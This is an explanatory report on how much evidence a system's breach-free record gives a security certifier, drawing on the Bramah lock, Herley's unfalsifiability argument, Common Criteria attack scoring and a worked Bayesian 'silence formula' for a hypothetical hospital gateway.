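# Certifying a system as secure when no attack has been observed: what counts as evidence

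## What a security certificate asserts, and why silence is ambiguous

A security certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a named system meets a stated security claim. Governments and industries rely on such certificates for smart cards, network equipment, payment terminals and other products that buyers cannot easily test. Most security claims concern confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes these respectively as preventing attackers from reading what they should not read, writing what they should not write, and disturbing the service for everyone else.

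A certifying body often has to sign a certificate before anyone has seriously attacked the system, or after years in which nobody reported a successful attack. The history of one padlock gives a reason to be careful about taking those quiet years as a sign of strength.

### The Bramah lock

Joseph Bramah's London lock-making firm kept a padlock in its Piccadilly window, with a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to pick it. Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) gives the usual date for the padlock, 1790, but two Science Museum Group records, *Bramah padlock and key* and *Challenge board for Bramah padlock*, date the lock and the notice to 1801. The prize therefore went unclaimed for fifty or sixty years, depending on which date is correct.

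In the summer of 1851 A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith who had come to London for the Great Exhibition, took up the challenge. He had thirty days, a private room, and access to the keyhole only. He opened the lock after spending fifty-one hours in the room over sixteen days. The contest's arbitrators signed that figure, and Churchill (2015) also gives it in *The spectacle of security*. The article *Lock* in the 1860 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica gives nineteen hours, but the arbitrators' count is safer to rely on. The firm paid under protest.

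The lock Hobbs picked had eighteen sliders, metal strips that the key pushes down to different depths. Its barrel could turn only when a notch in every slider lined up with a fixed plate. No workman can make eighteen sliders fit exactly alike, so a few bind harder than the rest when someone twists the barrel. Hobbs kept up a steady twist, felt for a slider that was binding, eased it along until it came loose, recorded its depth and went on to the next. The lock also had false notches, which let the barrel turn slightly and then stopped it. People had long supposed that these would defeat the method, but they only slowed Hobbs down, because he could recognize a slider caught in a false notch by its continued pressure against the plate.

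All those quiet years provided very little evidence that the lock was secure, because almost nobody had tried to pick it. Churchill found only one contestant before Hobbs, a mechanic who failed after a week-long trial in 1817, so the lock's reputation rested on about a week of serious effort. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica, lock-pickers had already opened earlier Bramah locks by the same basic method before the false notches were introduced, and the encyclopaedia itself had printed a description of the method nearly thirty years earlier, though its writer remarked that thieves did not seem to have read it.

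### Three explanations of a quiet record

In this report, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to defeat a security claim. An exploit is a worked-out way of using a particular vulnerability, often in the form of a program. An attack is an attempt against a real system, whether or not it succeeds. An incident is a security failure in a real system. In the Bramah case, the uneven binding of the sliders was the vulnerability, and Hobbs's tools and technique were the exploit.

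A remote-access gateway lets staff and suppliers log in to a hospital's network from outside. Suppose four hundred hospitals have used the same gateway for five years, and none has reported a breach. This could have happened in three ways.

The first explanation is that capable attackers tried to breach the gateway and failed because it is robust. The developer will offer this explanation, and it may be true.

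The second is that few people tried. Attackers may not have heard of the product, may have seen no money in it, or may have had an easier way in. Churchill quotes a journalist of the 1850s who observed that housebreakers took little interest in the great lock disputes, since a crowbar defeated the best locks as easily as the worst. Similarly, a criminal who can trick a hospital clerk into opening an infected attachment doesn't need to study the gateway, so the gateway's record stays clean because of a weakness somewhere else. If the hospitals then fix their email, criminals may turn to the gateway for the first time.

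The third is that attacks succeeded and nobody noticed. Britannica's writer had seen a tool, small enough to hide in the hand, that took an impression of a Bramah key in a moment and then worked as a key itself. A lock opened this way looks the same as one opened by its owner. The rival firm of Chubb sold a "detector" lock that partly solved this problem. It jammed if a picker lifted one of its levers too high, so the owner learned of the attempt the next time he used his key. But the detector caught only clumsy attempts, and Hobbs picked one of these locks in 1851 without setting it off. Similarly, an intruder who enters the gateway with a stolen password leaves a log entry that looks like that of a doctor working from home.

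A worse possibility is that someone has a working exploit and is saving it. Using an exploit can reveal it and let defenders repair the flaw, so a patient attacker may hold it back for a more valuable target or a crisis. Unlike someone who never tried to break in, this attacker has already found a way, perhaps by taking apart a second-hand gateway at home, where no hospital could see. The past five years are then a poor guide to the sixth, since the attacker chooses when to use the exploit.

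It is hard to say how often people find exploits and keep them secret, but usable exploits can exist even against products with enormous numbers of users and well-funded defenders. Böhme notes that at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, Manfred Paul demonstrated exploits against Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Chrome alone had some 3.5 billion users, and Google runs a dedicated team to hunt for flaws. Paul's work led to repairs, but someone with other motives could have kept the exploits secret.

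Different explanations may also apply to different hospitals. Fifty might have held out against serious attackers, three might have missed intrusions, and the rest might never have interested an attacker. Every hospital would still report zero breaches. How much these reports should change a certifier's confidence depends on how many serious attempts there were and how likely anyone was to notice a successful one.

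### Who does what in certification

Several parties are involved in a certificate, and they know different things. The developer builds the system, documents it, and in many schemes pays for the evaluation. A testing laboratory examines the system and tries to make it fail. The certifying body reviews the laboratory's work and signs the certificate. A regulator decides which products need a certificate before anyone may sell or use them, and what its claim must cover. The buyer relies on the certificate, usually without reading the laboratory's report and often in conditions the laboratory never tested. The gateway's buyers are the hospitals, which also hold most of the evidence about past intrusions. The certifier would have to ask them for it.

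*SoK* (2026) examines product evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It describes how laboratory evaluators spend most of their time checking whether a product refuses bad input, such as oversized packets, wrong passwords and broken digital credentials. They test this way because a security function mostly specifies what must not happen.

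*SoK* concludes that negative claims, such as the claim that a product refuses bad credentials, are harder than positive ones to stage, judge and support with evidence, and that the certificate gives both equal weight. To test a refusal, the evaluator has to be able to cause the failure, which sometimes requires a specially modified version of the product. The product must also refuse for the right reason, so a device that rejects a bad credential because of an unrelated error has not passed. Finally, the evaluator has to show that the refusal took place. A completed connection proves that it succeeded, but a correct rejection on an encrypted channel may look like a dropped connection.

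An investigator who judges a system after an incident starts with a known failure and reasons backward, through logs and damaged files, to the route the attacker took. One route is enough to establish that the system was insecure. A certifier has no incident to explain and must reason forward about every route that the relevant attackers might find, including routes nobody has thought of yet. The certifier must also decide when to stop looking, whereas an investigator can sometimes finish by explaining the failure.

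Buyers can also take a certificate to mean more than its signatories intended. In machine learning, for example, "certified robustness" is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier will not change its answer if an attacker alters the input by less than a set amount. *Position* (2025) points out that this guarantee does not show that the original answer was correct, or that nobody had already tampered with the input. It also does not cover larger changes, so a model can have a valid certificate and still be insecure.

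### Herley's asymmetry

Even a certifier who could watch the gateway indefinitely would face a logical problem, which Cormac Herley (2016) describes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from the idea that people who ask for security want certain bad outcomes never to happen. Y is the set of all systems for which those outcomes will never happen. He also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs.

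Observation can prove that a system does not belong to Y, the set of systems that never have a bad outcome, but it cannot prove that a system does. One bad outcome rules a system out. If none occurs, the observer has learned only that nothing has happened yet. Another year of watching does not help, because a bad outcome could still occur later.

Suppose an expert claims that measure X is necessary for security. To refute this, a critic would have to show a secure system that lacks X. But no observation can establish that a system is secure, so the claim cannot be refuted even if it is false. Herley, for example, had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. A believer in long passwords can answer that nobody has happened to guess it yet, and could say the same after thirty years.

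The claim that X is sufficient has no such protection, since one successful attack on a system with X refutes it.

Herley considers defining security as meeting a list of goals, which a laboratory can check. The claim is then only about the list. An attacker who uses an unlisted method still gets in, and a system that fails the list may never come to harm. Another option is to claim that X improves security, rather than that it is necessary, and to compare people who use X with people who do not. If the two groups fare equally well, defenders of X can still explain the result in several ways. X may matter only during an attack, just as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would need millions of users over several years to detect any benefit.

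Lists of required measures therefore tend to grow. A new attack, real or imagined, is a reason to add a requirement, but no observation is a conclusive reason to remove one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes the result as a selection pressure toward more controls, with friction against removing any. Incentives make this worse, because a regulator who removes a requirement cannot prove that doing so was harmless and will look foolish if a breach follows.

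Some of the resulting lists are impossible to obey. A separate random password for each account is enough to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another. If we treat that measure as necessary, a person with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords must memorise 4,525 random bits (4,000 for the passwords and 525 for matching them to accounts), which Herley compares to learning 1,362 digits of pi. There is also no principled way to decide what to drop. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely on which advice to ordinary users mattered most. For a certifier, this means that a long, fully ticked checklist is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of its items may never have affected outcomes.

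### Claims that can be tested

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's thesis "both true and not true". He agreed that nobody can show a cipher to be secure, only that many clever people have failed to break it. But he thought people could still compare security measures and estimate their cost-effectiveness, though often more by judgment than by science. Herley replied in the comments that he agreed and wanted more of these comparisons. He worried that people could always use the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" to justify a measure despite a lack of measurable benefit.

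A stronger objection is that Herley asks for the wrong kind of support. *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017), which responds to a later survey that he co-wrote, argues that falsification is an outdated test of whether a field is scientific. Meteorologists cannot run controlled experiments on hurricanes, but they still learn from structured observation, case studies and models. On this view, evidence can support a claim by degrees without proving it. This seems right, and it is how certifiers have to work. But it does not justify the unqualified statement that a system "is secure", because it is still unclear what would count as evidence for or against that statement.

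Herley's own paper suggests how to make security claims testable. His first formal claim is that a prediction that something will happen cannot be falsified unless an interval is specified. He also allows that a claim about a security measure becomes testable once someone states the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, "the gateway is secure" becomes testable when restated as "over the next twelve months, no outsider without a valid login, using public tools and up to three months of work, will read patient records through the gateway." One such intrusion would refute the restated claim. A year with no observed intrusion would support it to some degree, provided that outsiders of that kind tried and that the hospitals would have noticed a success. Certification schemes can score the effort available to such an attacker, which helps limit what "sufficiently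 motivated" can mean.

A certificate is mainly a claim that a system's security measures are sufficient to withstand a particular attacker. Herley's argument leaves such claims open to correction, but the list of requirements behind the certificate is hard to correct.

Even the narrow claim faces two difficulties. First, the certifier signs at the start of the twelve months, before the observations that would test the claim exist, and so has to rely on past use, commissioned attacks and analysis of the design. Second, Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. That assumption fails when an intrusion goes unnoticed, so the certifier is in a worse position than Herley supposes.

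Böhme argues that we must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. He recommends treating each flaw found as a counterexample and using it to repair both the system and the method that missed it. A certifier who accepts this will not certify that such a system is free of flaws. The claim has to be about what a particular attacker can find and use in a particular time.

In *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), an interview a year after his paper, Herley suggested a check that anyone can apply, which is to try to describe the evidence that would convince you that you are wrong. For the gateway, that means writing down before signing which observations would lead the certifying body to withdraw the certificate. If nobody can name one, the hospitals have learned nothing from the certificate about what to expect.

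## Stating the claim: which system, which attacker, for how long

Suppose the gateway's developer applies for a certificate and describes the product as secure. The certifier first has to find out which version and settings the developer means. The 400 hospitals have used the gateway for five years, or 2,000 hospital-years in total, without a reported breach, but in that time the developer has issued updates and each hospital has chosen its own settings. Assume the login software, which faces the internet, has not changed, so the whole record bears on it. The administration page has changed several times, so its present version has a much shorter record.

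The certifier also needs to know what the gateway protects, against whom and for how long, and what event would show that the protection had failed. Each answer narrows the claim. A narrow claim is easier to test but may leave out what a hospital is worried about. A developer paying for the evaluation has a reason to prefer an easy one.

### The security target

Under Common Criteria, the developer must put most of these answers in writing. The target of evaluation is the product, or part of a product, that the laboratory examines. The security target is the document that states the developer's claims about it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets the rules for the EU's Common Criteria scheme, this document covers the product's intended use and the risks of that use, the objectives that respond to those risks, and a set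 of security requirements. A developer can start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of product such as smart cards.

Some of the requirements are functional and state what the product must do, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. Others are assurance requirements, which specify the work the developer and the laboratory must do to justify confidence in those functions. Common Criteria groups the assurance requirements into seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

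A higher EAL means closer scrutiny of whatever the security target claims, so a product with a modest claim can still earn a high level. Buyers can easily mistake that level for a measure of the product's strength. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, cites a 2004 version of Windows that held an EAL4 certificate. A researcher named Shapiro pointed out that the evaluation had assumed a well-managed community of users who were not hostile. That assumption does not hold for an office computer on the open internet.

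Vulnerability analysis is the part of the standard that deals most directly with attackers. It has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Each level sets which attacker the product must resist and how the laboratory must search for weaknesses. The table below follows the evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | Scores at which a successful attack fails the product | How the laboratory searches |
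|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 0–9 | Looks in public sources for known weaknesses |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 0–9 | Adds the evaluator's own analysis, without a fixed plan |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 0–13 | Studies the design evidence, concentrating on parts that look doubtful |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 0–19 | Works through all the design evidence by a plan set in advance |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 0–24 | Works to a similar plan, in the role of a stronger attacker |

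The first two levels assume the same attacker and differ only in how hard the laboratory searches for attacks. At every level, a pass means the laboratory found no successful attack within the limit, and someone who searches harder may still find one.

### Scoring an attack

The scores measure how much effort an attack takes. An evaluator rates the attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
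|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3; sensitive (confined to particular teams at the developer) 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
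| Access | Unlimited 0; easy (under a day, fewer than ten units) 1; moderate (under a month, fewer than a hundred units) 4; difficult (a month or more, or at least a hundred units) 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The manual gives a simple example. A terminal asks for a code of at least four digits, all different, and rejects runs such as 3456. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit codes without a repeated digit, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets the count after five minutes, so an attacker can try five codes every five minutes, or sixty an hour. On average he needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours. He needs no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals. The attack scores 1 point, and the product fails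 at every level.

Suppose an expert buys a second-hand gateway, studies it at home for two months with free software, and finds a way past the login page that works over the internet in minutes. The two months score 7 and the expertise scores 6. The other three factors score 0 because public documents were enough, the expert had unlimited access to the unit, and the equipment was standard. The total of 13 makes this an Enhanced-Basic attack, so the gateway could still pass at AVA_VAN.2 but fails at AVA_VAN.3.

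If the same expert had needed three months, the attack would have scored 10 for elapsed time and 16 in total. The gateway could then have passed at AVA_VAN.3 with the same flaw. As Common Criteria acknowledges, evaluators often estimate these figures instead of carrying out the whole attack, so a difference of one month between two estimates of the time needed can decide the result.

The manual acknowledges that its numbers are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for different technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, interprets the scoring for one such group of products. Several flaws that each look hard to exploit may also be easy to exploit together, which scoring each flaw separately will miss.

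A claim about resistance needs a date as well as a score, because scores can also fall after the laboratory has finished. Once somebody publishes a working attack tool, later attackers need little of the time or skill that its inventor needed. If the gateway expert posted her program online, a layman could break in the same afternoon, and his attack would score 0 even though the gateway had not changed since it passed.

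Even with these faults, the table helps a certifier greatly by replacing "a sufficiently motivated attacker", the phrase that worried Herley, with something two people can argue about. The table gives no points for motivation itself. Common Criteria explains that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to work out from an attacker's motivation how likely an attack is. A certifier can instead score the skill and resources that a motivated attacker would bring.

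### "Substantial" and "high" in the EU scheme

The EU's scheme, EUCC, reduces the five levels to two labels. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 correspond to "substantial" assurance, and AVA_VAN.3 through AVA_VAN.5 to "high".

The second label is easy to misread. A product at AVA_VAN.3 has "high" assurance but only has to resist an Enhanced-Basic attacker, two grades below the attacker Common Criteria calls High. A "high" product may therefore fall to a 14-point attack, even though others with the same label must withstand attacks of up to 24 points. The official mark has to show the AVA_VAN level next to the label, so a careful buyer can tell these products apart.

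AVA_VAN.3 is probably the highest level available for the gateway. The regulation allows AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 mainly for smart cards and similar devices, and for hardware with a casing built to resist direct attack, such as payment terminals. Both categories have their own specialised evaluation methods. To be certified at these levels, any other product needs a suitable protection profile on the regulation's list or, in exceptional cases, special approval.

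### An attacker fixed in advance: the design basis threat

Nuclear regulators specify the attackers before anyone designs the defences. Their official description of the attackers a site's security system must defeat is called a design basis threat. US regulations have contained one since 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects power companies to defend against it "with high assurance".

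The public version, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), describes attackers who have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They know which equipment to destroy, have automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from someone inside the plant. They may come in several groups through several entrances, use vehicle bombs on land or water, and mount a cyber attack. The rule does not state how many attackers there are or how large the bombs may be. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that these details are in documents that the public cannot see. Publishing them would tell an attacker what he had to exceed, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from judging whether the regulator has assumed a strong enough attacker. By contrast, anyone can check a Common Criteria score against the published table.

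The IAEA (2021), the international nuclear agency, advises governments on how to write these descriptions of attackers. Officials start from a national threat assessment and pick out the attackers who could cause unacceptable harm at the kind of site in question. They group these attackers into types, giving each type a combination of abilities that one real attacker could plausibly have, rather than the worst features of all of them. They then adjust the assumed abilities for policy reasons. They tend to raise them out of caution, but may lower them because of cost. Finally, they fit the description to the particular site.

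For a certifier who has seen no attacks, one IAEA rule is especially important: officials should not exclude an attacker from the official threat on the grounds that existing defences would stop him. If they did, the operator could later remove those defences, since nothing in the official threat would require them. The IAEA also urges caution about excluding a highly capable attacker merely because he seems to lack a motive, and it asks officials to record their reasons and review the decision when new information arrives.

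The certifier should choose the attacker for the claim by considering how much harm an intrusion would do to the hospitals and who could plausibly carry it out. The gateway's developer might argue that a Basic attacker is enough, because five years without an observed attack show that skilled attackers have no interest in the product. The record cannot establish that, for the reasons already given, and interest can change faster than a certificate can be revised. Once the attacker is chosen, the certifier can consider the record as possible evidence that the gateway resists that attacker.

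Specifying one attacker also leaves others out. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the NRC revised its rule to cover attacks from land, water and the internet, but not from the air. The IAEA's guidance treats such limits as necessary because an operator cannot defend a site against every possible enemy. Under that guidance, the state takes the main responsibility for attackers above a stated level of capability, though the operator may still have to help. Security certificates often exclude an attack without naming anyone responsible for dealing with it.

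### How certified products come to have basic flaws

A precise claim can still describe a product that hospitals don't run. Under the EUCC rules, every product sold with reference to a certificate must be strictly identical to the one that the laboratory evaluated, but software rarely stays the same for long. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists a repair of an exploitable vulnerability among the "major changes" that should lead to a new evaluation. Until the laboratory has done that work, a hospital must choose between the repaired version, which nobody has evaluated, and the evaluated version, which has a known flaw. Installing the repair is the sensible choice, but the certificate then no longer describes the gateway that the hospital runs.

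A security claim can also depend on the product's surroundings. Common Criteria lets an evaluator treat a weakness as infeasible to exploit if something in those surroundings blocks the attack. For example, a laboratory might disregard a flaw in the gateway's administration page because the instructions tell hospitals to keep that page off the internet. That reasoning is sound only for hospitals that followed the instructions. The European Commission's 2025 amendment at least requires ENISA to publish the security target for each certificate, so a hospital can look up the conditions its set-up has to meet.

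Developers also have a financial reason to keep the target of evaluation small. Janovsky and colleagues report that an evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* suggests how much an evaluation can miss. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) examined 45 families of industrial control products from ten major vendors, all in active use in places such as water plants, power stations and factories. They recorded each product's network traffic, reverse-engineered its software to see how it handled commands, and checked for basic protections, such as whether a device verified who was sending it commands. Every product had at least one trivial vulnerability.

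The team reported 53 vulnerabilities. Of these, 21 exposed passwords or other credentials, and 18 let an attacker manipulate the device, usually by altering its firmware, the software built into it. Another ten let an attacker run their own code, and the remaining four let an attacker bypass the login. About 78% of the devices had no cryptographic signing of firmware, so they could not reliably distinguish the vendor's updates from an attacker's.

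But 74% of the products held at least one of four security certificates. Two of the schemes drew on IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial control systems, and one drew on Common Criteria.

Wetzels and colleagues partly blame vague descriptions of the attacker. IEC 62443 defines its levels with phrases such as "moderate resources" and "sophisticated means", which auditors can interpret differently. The researchers imagine a teenager who plays in hacking competitions and has a few weeks to spare, some free analysis software and a Wikipedia-level understanding of Modbus, a common industrial protocol. She could break most vendors' private extensions of the protocol, but it is unclear whether she belongs at level 3 or level 4, which is meant for state-sponsored attackers.

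In the Common Criteria table, her attack scores 4 points for taking a few weeks and 3 for her proficiency. If she can easily get hold of a device, everything else scores 0. The total of 7 makes it a Basic attack, and a product it defeats fails at all five AVA_VAN levels. Even if an evaluator rated her as an expert, her attack would score only 10, just inside the Enhanced-Basic band.

Some evaluations also left out the parts an attacker would try first. Targets of evaluation often excluded the vendor's own engineering functions, which staff use to reprogram a device, or the networking software the vendor had bought from another company.

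In other cases the laboratory tested a function when it should have tested the security of that function. An evaluator opens the vendor's engineering program, types a wrong password and is refused, so the password requirement appears to work. But in some products only the program on the engineer's computer checks the password, and the device executes any command it receives, so an attacker can bypass the check by writing his own program. To discover this, the evaluator has to send the device a command without logging in, which may first require weeks of working out an undocumented protocol. This is an example of the difficulty with negative claims that *SoK* described.

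The study does not show that certificates are worthless. Having at least one trivial vulnerability is a coarse measure, and the published results do not compare certified with uncertified products, so the certified ones may have had fewer flaws. The sample came from equipment common among customers of Forescout, the security company where two of the three authors worked. The team and the vendors never reached agreement on between 11 and 14 of the issues. Still, a device that obeys commands from anyone should fail an evaluation that includes a serious attempt to break in.

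### The gateway's claim in full

With these failures in mind, the certifier and the developer might agree on the following wording.

> This certificate covers version 6.2 of the gateway, including its login page, administration page, update mechanism and third-party software. It applies when two-step login is switched on and the administration page is closed to the internet. For twelve months from signature, no outsider who starts without a working login can read or alter patient records through the gateway with an attack that scores 13 points or fewer on the 2022 Common Criteria table. The claim fails if such an attack succeeds at a hospital using these settings, or if anyone demonstrates one on a test unit.

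The earlier version of this claim was that no outsider *will* read patient records. A very weak gateway could satisfy that for a year if nobody attacked it. The new wording is about what an outsider *can* do, so a laboratory demonstration is enough to refute it, and the certifier doesn't have to wait for a break-in at a hospital. The twelve months are still necessary because new tools may bring an attack below the limit.

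The 13-point limit fits the outsider in the earlier version, who had public tools and three months. If he is proficient, he scores 10 for time and 3 for skill. The claim also covers an expert with two months, who scores 13, but not an expert with three months, who scores 16. In Common Criteria terms, the claim requires AVA_VAN.3, which the EU scheme would label "high".

Altering records includes encrypting them for ransom. The claim leaves out hospital staff who misuse their access, floods of traffic that only stop the service, and intruders who start with a stolen login. Leaving out stolen logins is the most serious omission, since stealing a login may be the easier way in. As in the nuclear example, the certificate should state who deals with each excluded attack. Hospitals would deal with stolen logins, since they can train staff and watch for odd behaviour, and the national cybersecurity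 authority would be mainly responsible for attackers above 13 points.

The parties also need to agree in advance on who will score a successful attack. The developer would have an incentive to argue that the intruder must have been an expert who worked for three months, because that would put the attack at 16 points and rescue the claim. An independent laboratory should do the scoring, and it should score the easiest way of carrying out the attack, even if the intruder used a harder one.

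## Calculating what a quiet record is worth

The gateway's login software has faced the internet for five years without a reported breach. The certificate will claim that no outsider can get past it with an attack scoring 13 points or fewer. Here, a "flaw" means any vulnerability that would allow such an attack. A certifier can use three numbers to calculate how much this record lowers the probability of a flaw.

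### The silence formula

Let a be the number of serious attempts per year across all 400 hospitals. An attempt is serious if the attacker has the skill and resources that the claim describes. The gateway's exposure is the total number of serious attempts over the five years. Let s be the chance that a serious attempt succeeds if a flaw exists, and let d, the detection probability, be the chance that somebody notices and reports a successful attack.

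If the system has a flaw, attackers succeed a × s times a year on average, and the certifier hears about a × s × d of them. Over t years, the expected number of reports is a × s × d × t.

To find the chance of hearing nothing at all, cut the t years into n slices, each too short to contain more than one report. If attempts arrive at random and at a steady average rate, each slice has a chance of asdt/n of containing a report. The chance that every slice is empty is then (1 − asdt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−asdt), where exp(−x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power −x. So:

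> Chance of silence if a flaw exists = exp(−a·s·d·t)

If no flaw exists, there is nothing to exploit, and apart from false alarms the chance of silence is 1.

Bayes' rule turns these two figures into the chance of a flaw given the silence:

> Chance of a flaw after silence = P × exp(−a·s·d·t) ÷ [P × exp(−a·s·d·t) + (1 − P)]

P is the prior, the chance the certifier gave to a flaw before looking at the record. Suppose the prior is 50%, attackers make 20 serious attempts a year, an attempt on a flawed gateway succeeds one time in ten, and hospitals notice half of the successes. Over five years, a flaw should have produced 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 reports. The chance of getting no reports despite the flaw is exp(−5), or 0.0067.

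If 1,000 flawed gateways and 1,000 sound ones all had this history, about seven of the flawed ones would still have a clean record after five years, along with all 1,000 sound ones. A certifier who picked one of those 1,007 at random would have about a 0.7% chance of getting a flawed one.

The table repeats the calculation with fewer attempts and with worse detection. The prior, the success chance and the five years stay the same.

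| Gateway | Serious attempts a year (a) | Detection probability (d) | Reports expected in five years if a flaw exists | Chance of silence if a flaw exists | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often attacked, well monitored | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Rarely attacked | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 48.7% |
| Often attacked, poorly monitored | 20 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 47.5% |

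All three gateways have the same record of five years in 400 hospitals with no reported breach. That record is close to decisive evidence that the well-monitored gateway is secure, but it has barely moved the certifier's estimate from 50% for the other two.

The two gateways with weak records pose different dangers. If the poorly monitored gateway has a flaw, attackers have already got in about ten times and the hospitals have probably missed every intrusion, so the chance that strangers have already read patient records is also about 47.5%. For the rarely attacked gateway, that chance is only about 2%, and the danger lies in future attacks. If attempts stay at one every five years, the chance of a successful intrusion in the sixth year is about 1%. If criminals take an interest and attempts jump to 20 a year, that chance rises to 42%.

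### Likelihood ratios and the starting probability

A likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if the system has an exploitable flaw, divided by its chance if the system has none. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. A system without a flaw is certain to have a quiet record, so the ratio here is exp(−asdt), which is 0.0067, 0.95 and 0.90 for the three gateways in the table. The certifier multiplies this ratio by the prior odds of a flaw to get the updated odds. A 50% prior is odds of 1 to 1, so the odds of a flaw in the well-monitored gateway fall to about 1 to 148.

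The ratio depends only on how many reports the certifier should have expected. Silence cuts the odds of a flaw by a factor of 2 when that number is 0.7, 20 when it is 3, and 100 when it is 4.6. If the number is well below one, silence is very weak evidence that the system is secure, however many years it has lasted.

The 50% prior may be too generous. If Böhme is right to assume exploitable flaws in every large system, the prior should be much higher. With a prior of 90%, the chance of a flaw in the well-monitored gateway still falls to 5.7%, but for the other two it stays at about 89%. With a prior of 99%, even the well-monitored gateway has a 40% chance of a flaw, and nobody should certify it on its record alone. But Böhme's argument covers every exploitable flaw, including those that only a very well-equipped attacker could use. The gateway's claim only goes up to 13 points, so its prior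 should be lower than his argument suggests, though it is hard to say by how much.

The developer's earlier products might supply a prior. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the developer's last eight products all proved secure, that gives 9/10, or a prior of 10% for a flaw. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the new product has to resemble the old ones closely, and that nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A further problem in security is that the developer probably counts those eight products as secure only because nobody reported a breach.

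### Sober on absence of evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober has shown that the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true, at least for anyone who measures evidence with likelihood ratios. If it were, a quiet record would be worth nothing to a certifier.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, restates Sober's argument using the example of an expedition searching for a fossil. Let h be the hypothesis that a certain intermediate species existed, and e the discovery of its fossil. Finding the fossil is more likely if the species existed than if it did not. Under either hypothesis, the probabilities of finding it and of not finding it add up to one, so finding nothing is less likely if the species existed, and it counts against h to some degree. In symbols, P(e | h) > P(e | not h) exactly when P(not e | h) < P(not e | not h). A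 reported breach through the login software would be evidence of a flaw, so the lack of such a report is evidence against one.

Sober reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence. By the silence formula, the evidence is weak when a search was unlikely to succeed even if there was something to find, as with the rarely attacked and poorly monitored gateways.

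Strevens also sets aside expeditions that never finished digging, perhaps because the truck broke down on the way. Their failure to bring back a fossil is no evidence. Many hospitals may be in this position. If a hospital keeps no login records and has never looked for intruders, its detection probability is close to zero, and its report of "no breaches" should carry almost no weight. A certifier who counts that report alongside one from a hospital that searched its logs and found nothing will overrate the record.

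### The rule of three

Statisticians use about 3/n as a shortcut for the 95% upper bound on the failure chance after n trials without a failure. If each trial fails with chance p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. The bound is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.01% after 30,000. This is the same arithmetic as the silence formula, since a run expected to produce three failures has only a 5% chance of producing none.

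The bound is valid as long as future use resembles the trials, but attackers don't behave like ordinary users. Suppose each hospital handles 500 staff logins a day, for a total of 365 million across all the hospitals over five years, and none has opened the wrong account. The rule of three puts the chance of failure per login below about eight in a billion. But suppose the developer left a master password in the software for its own engineers. Staff would never type it by accident, so the 365 million logins didn't test it, but an attacker who had taken the software apart would type it on the first attempt.

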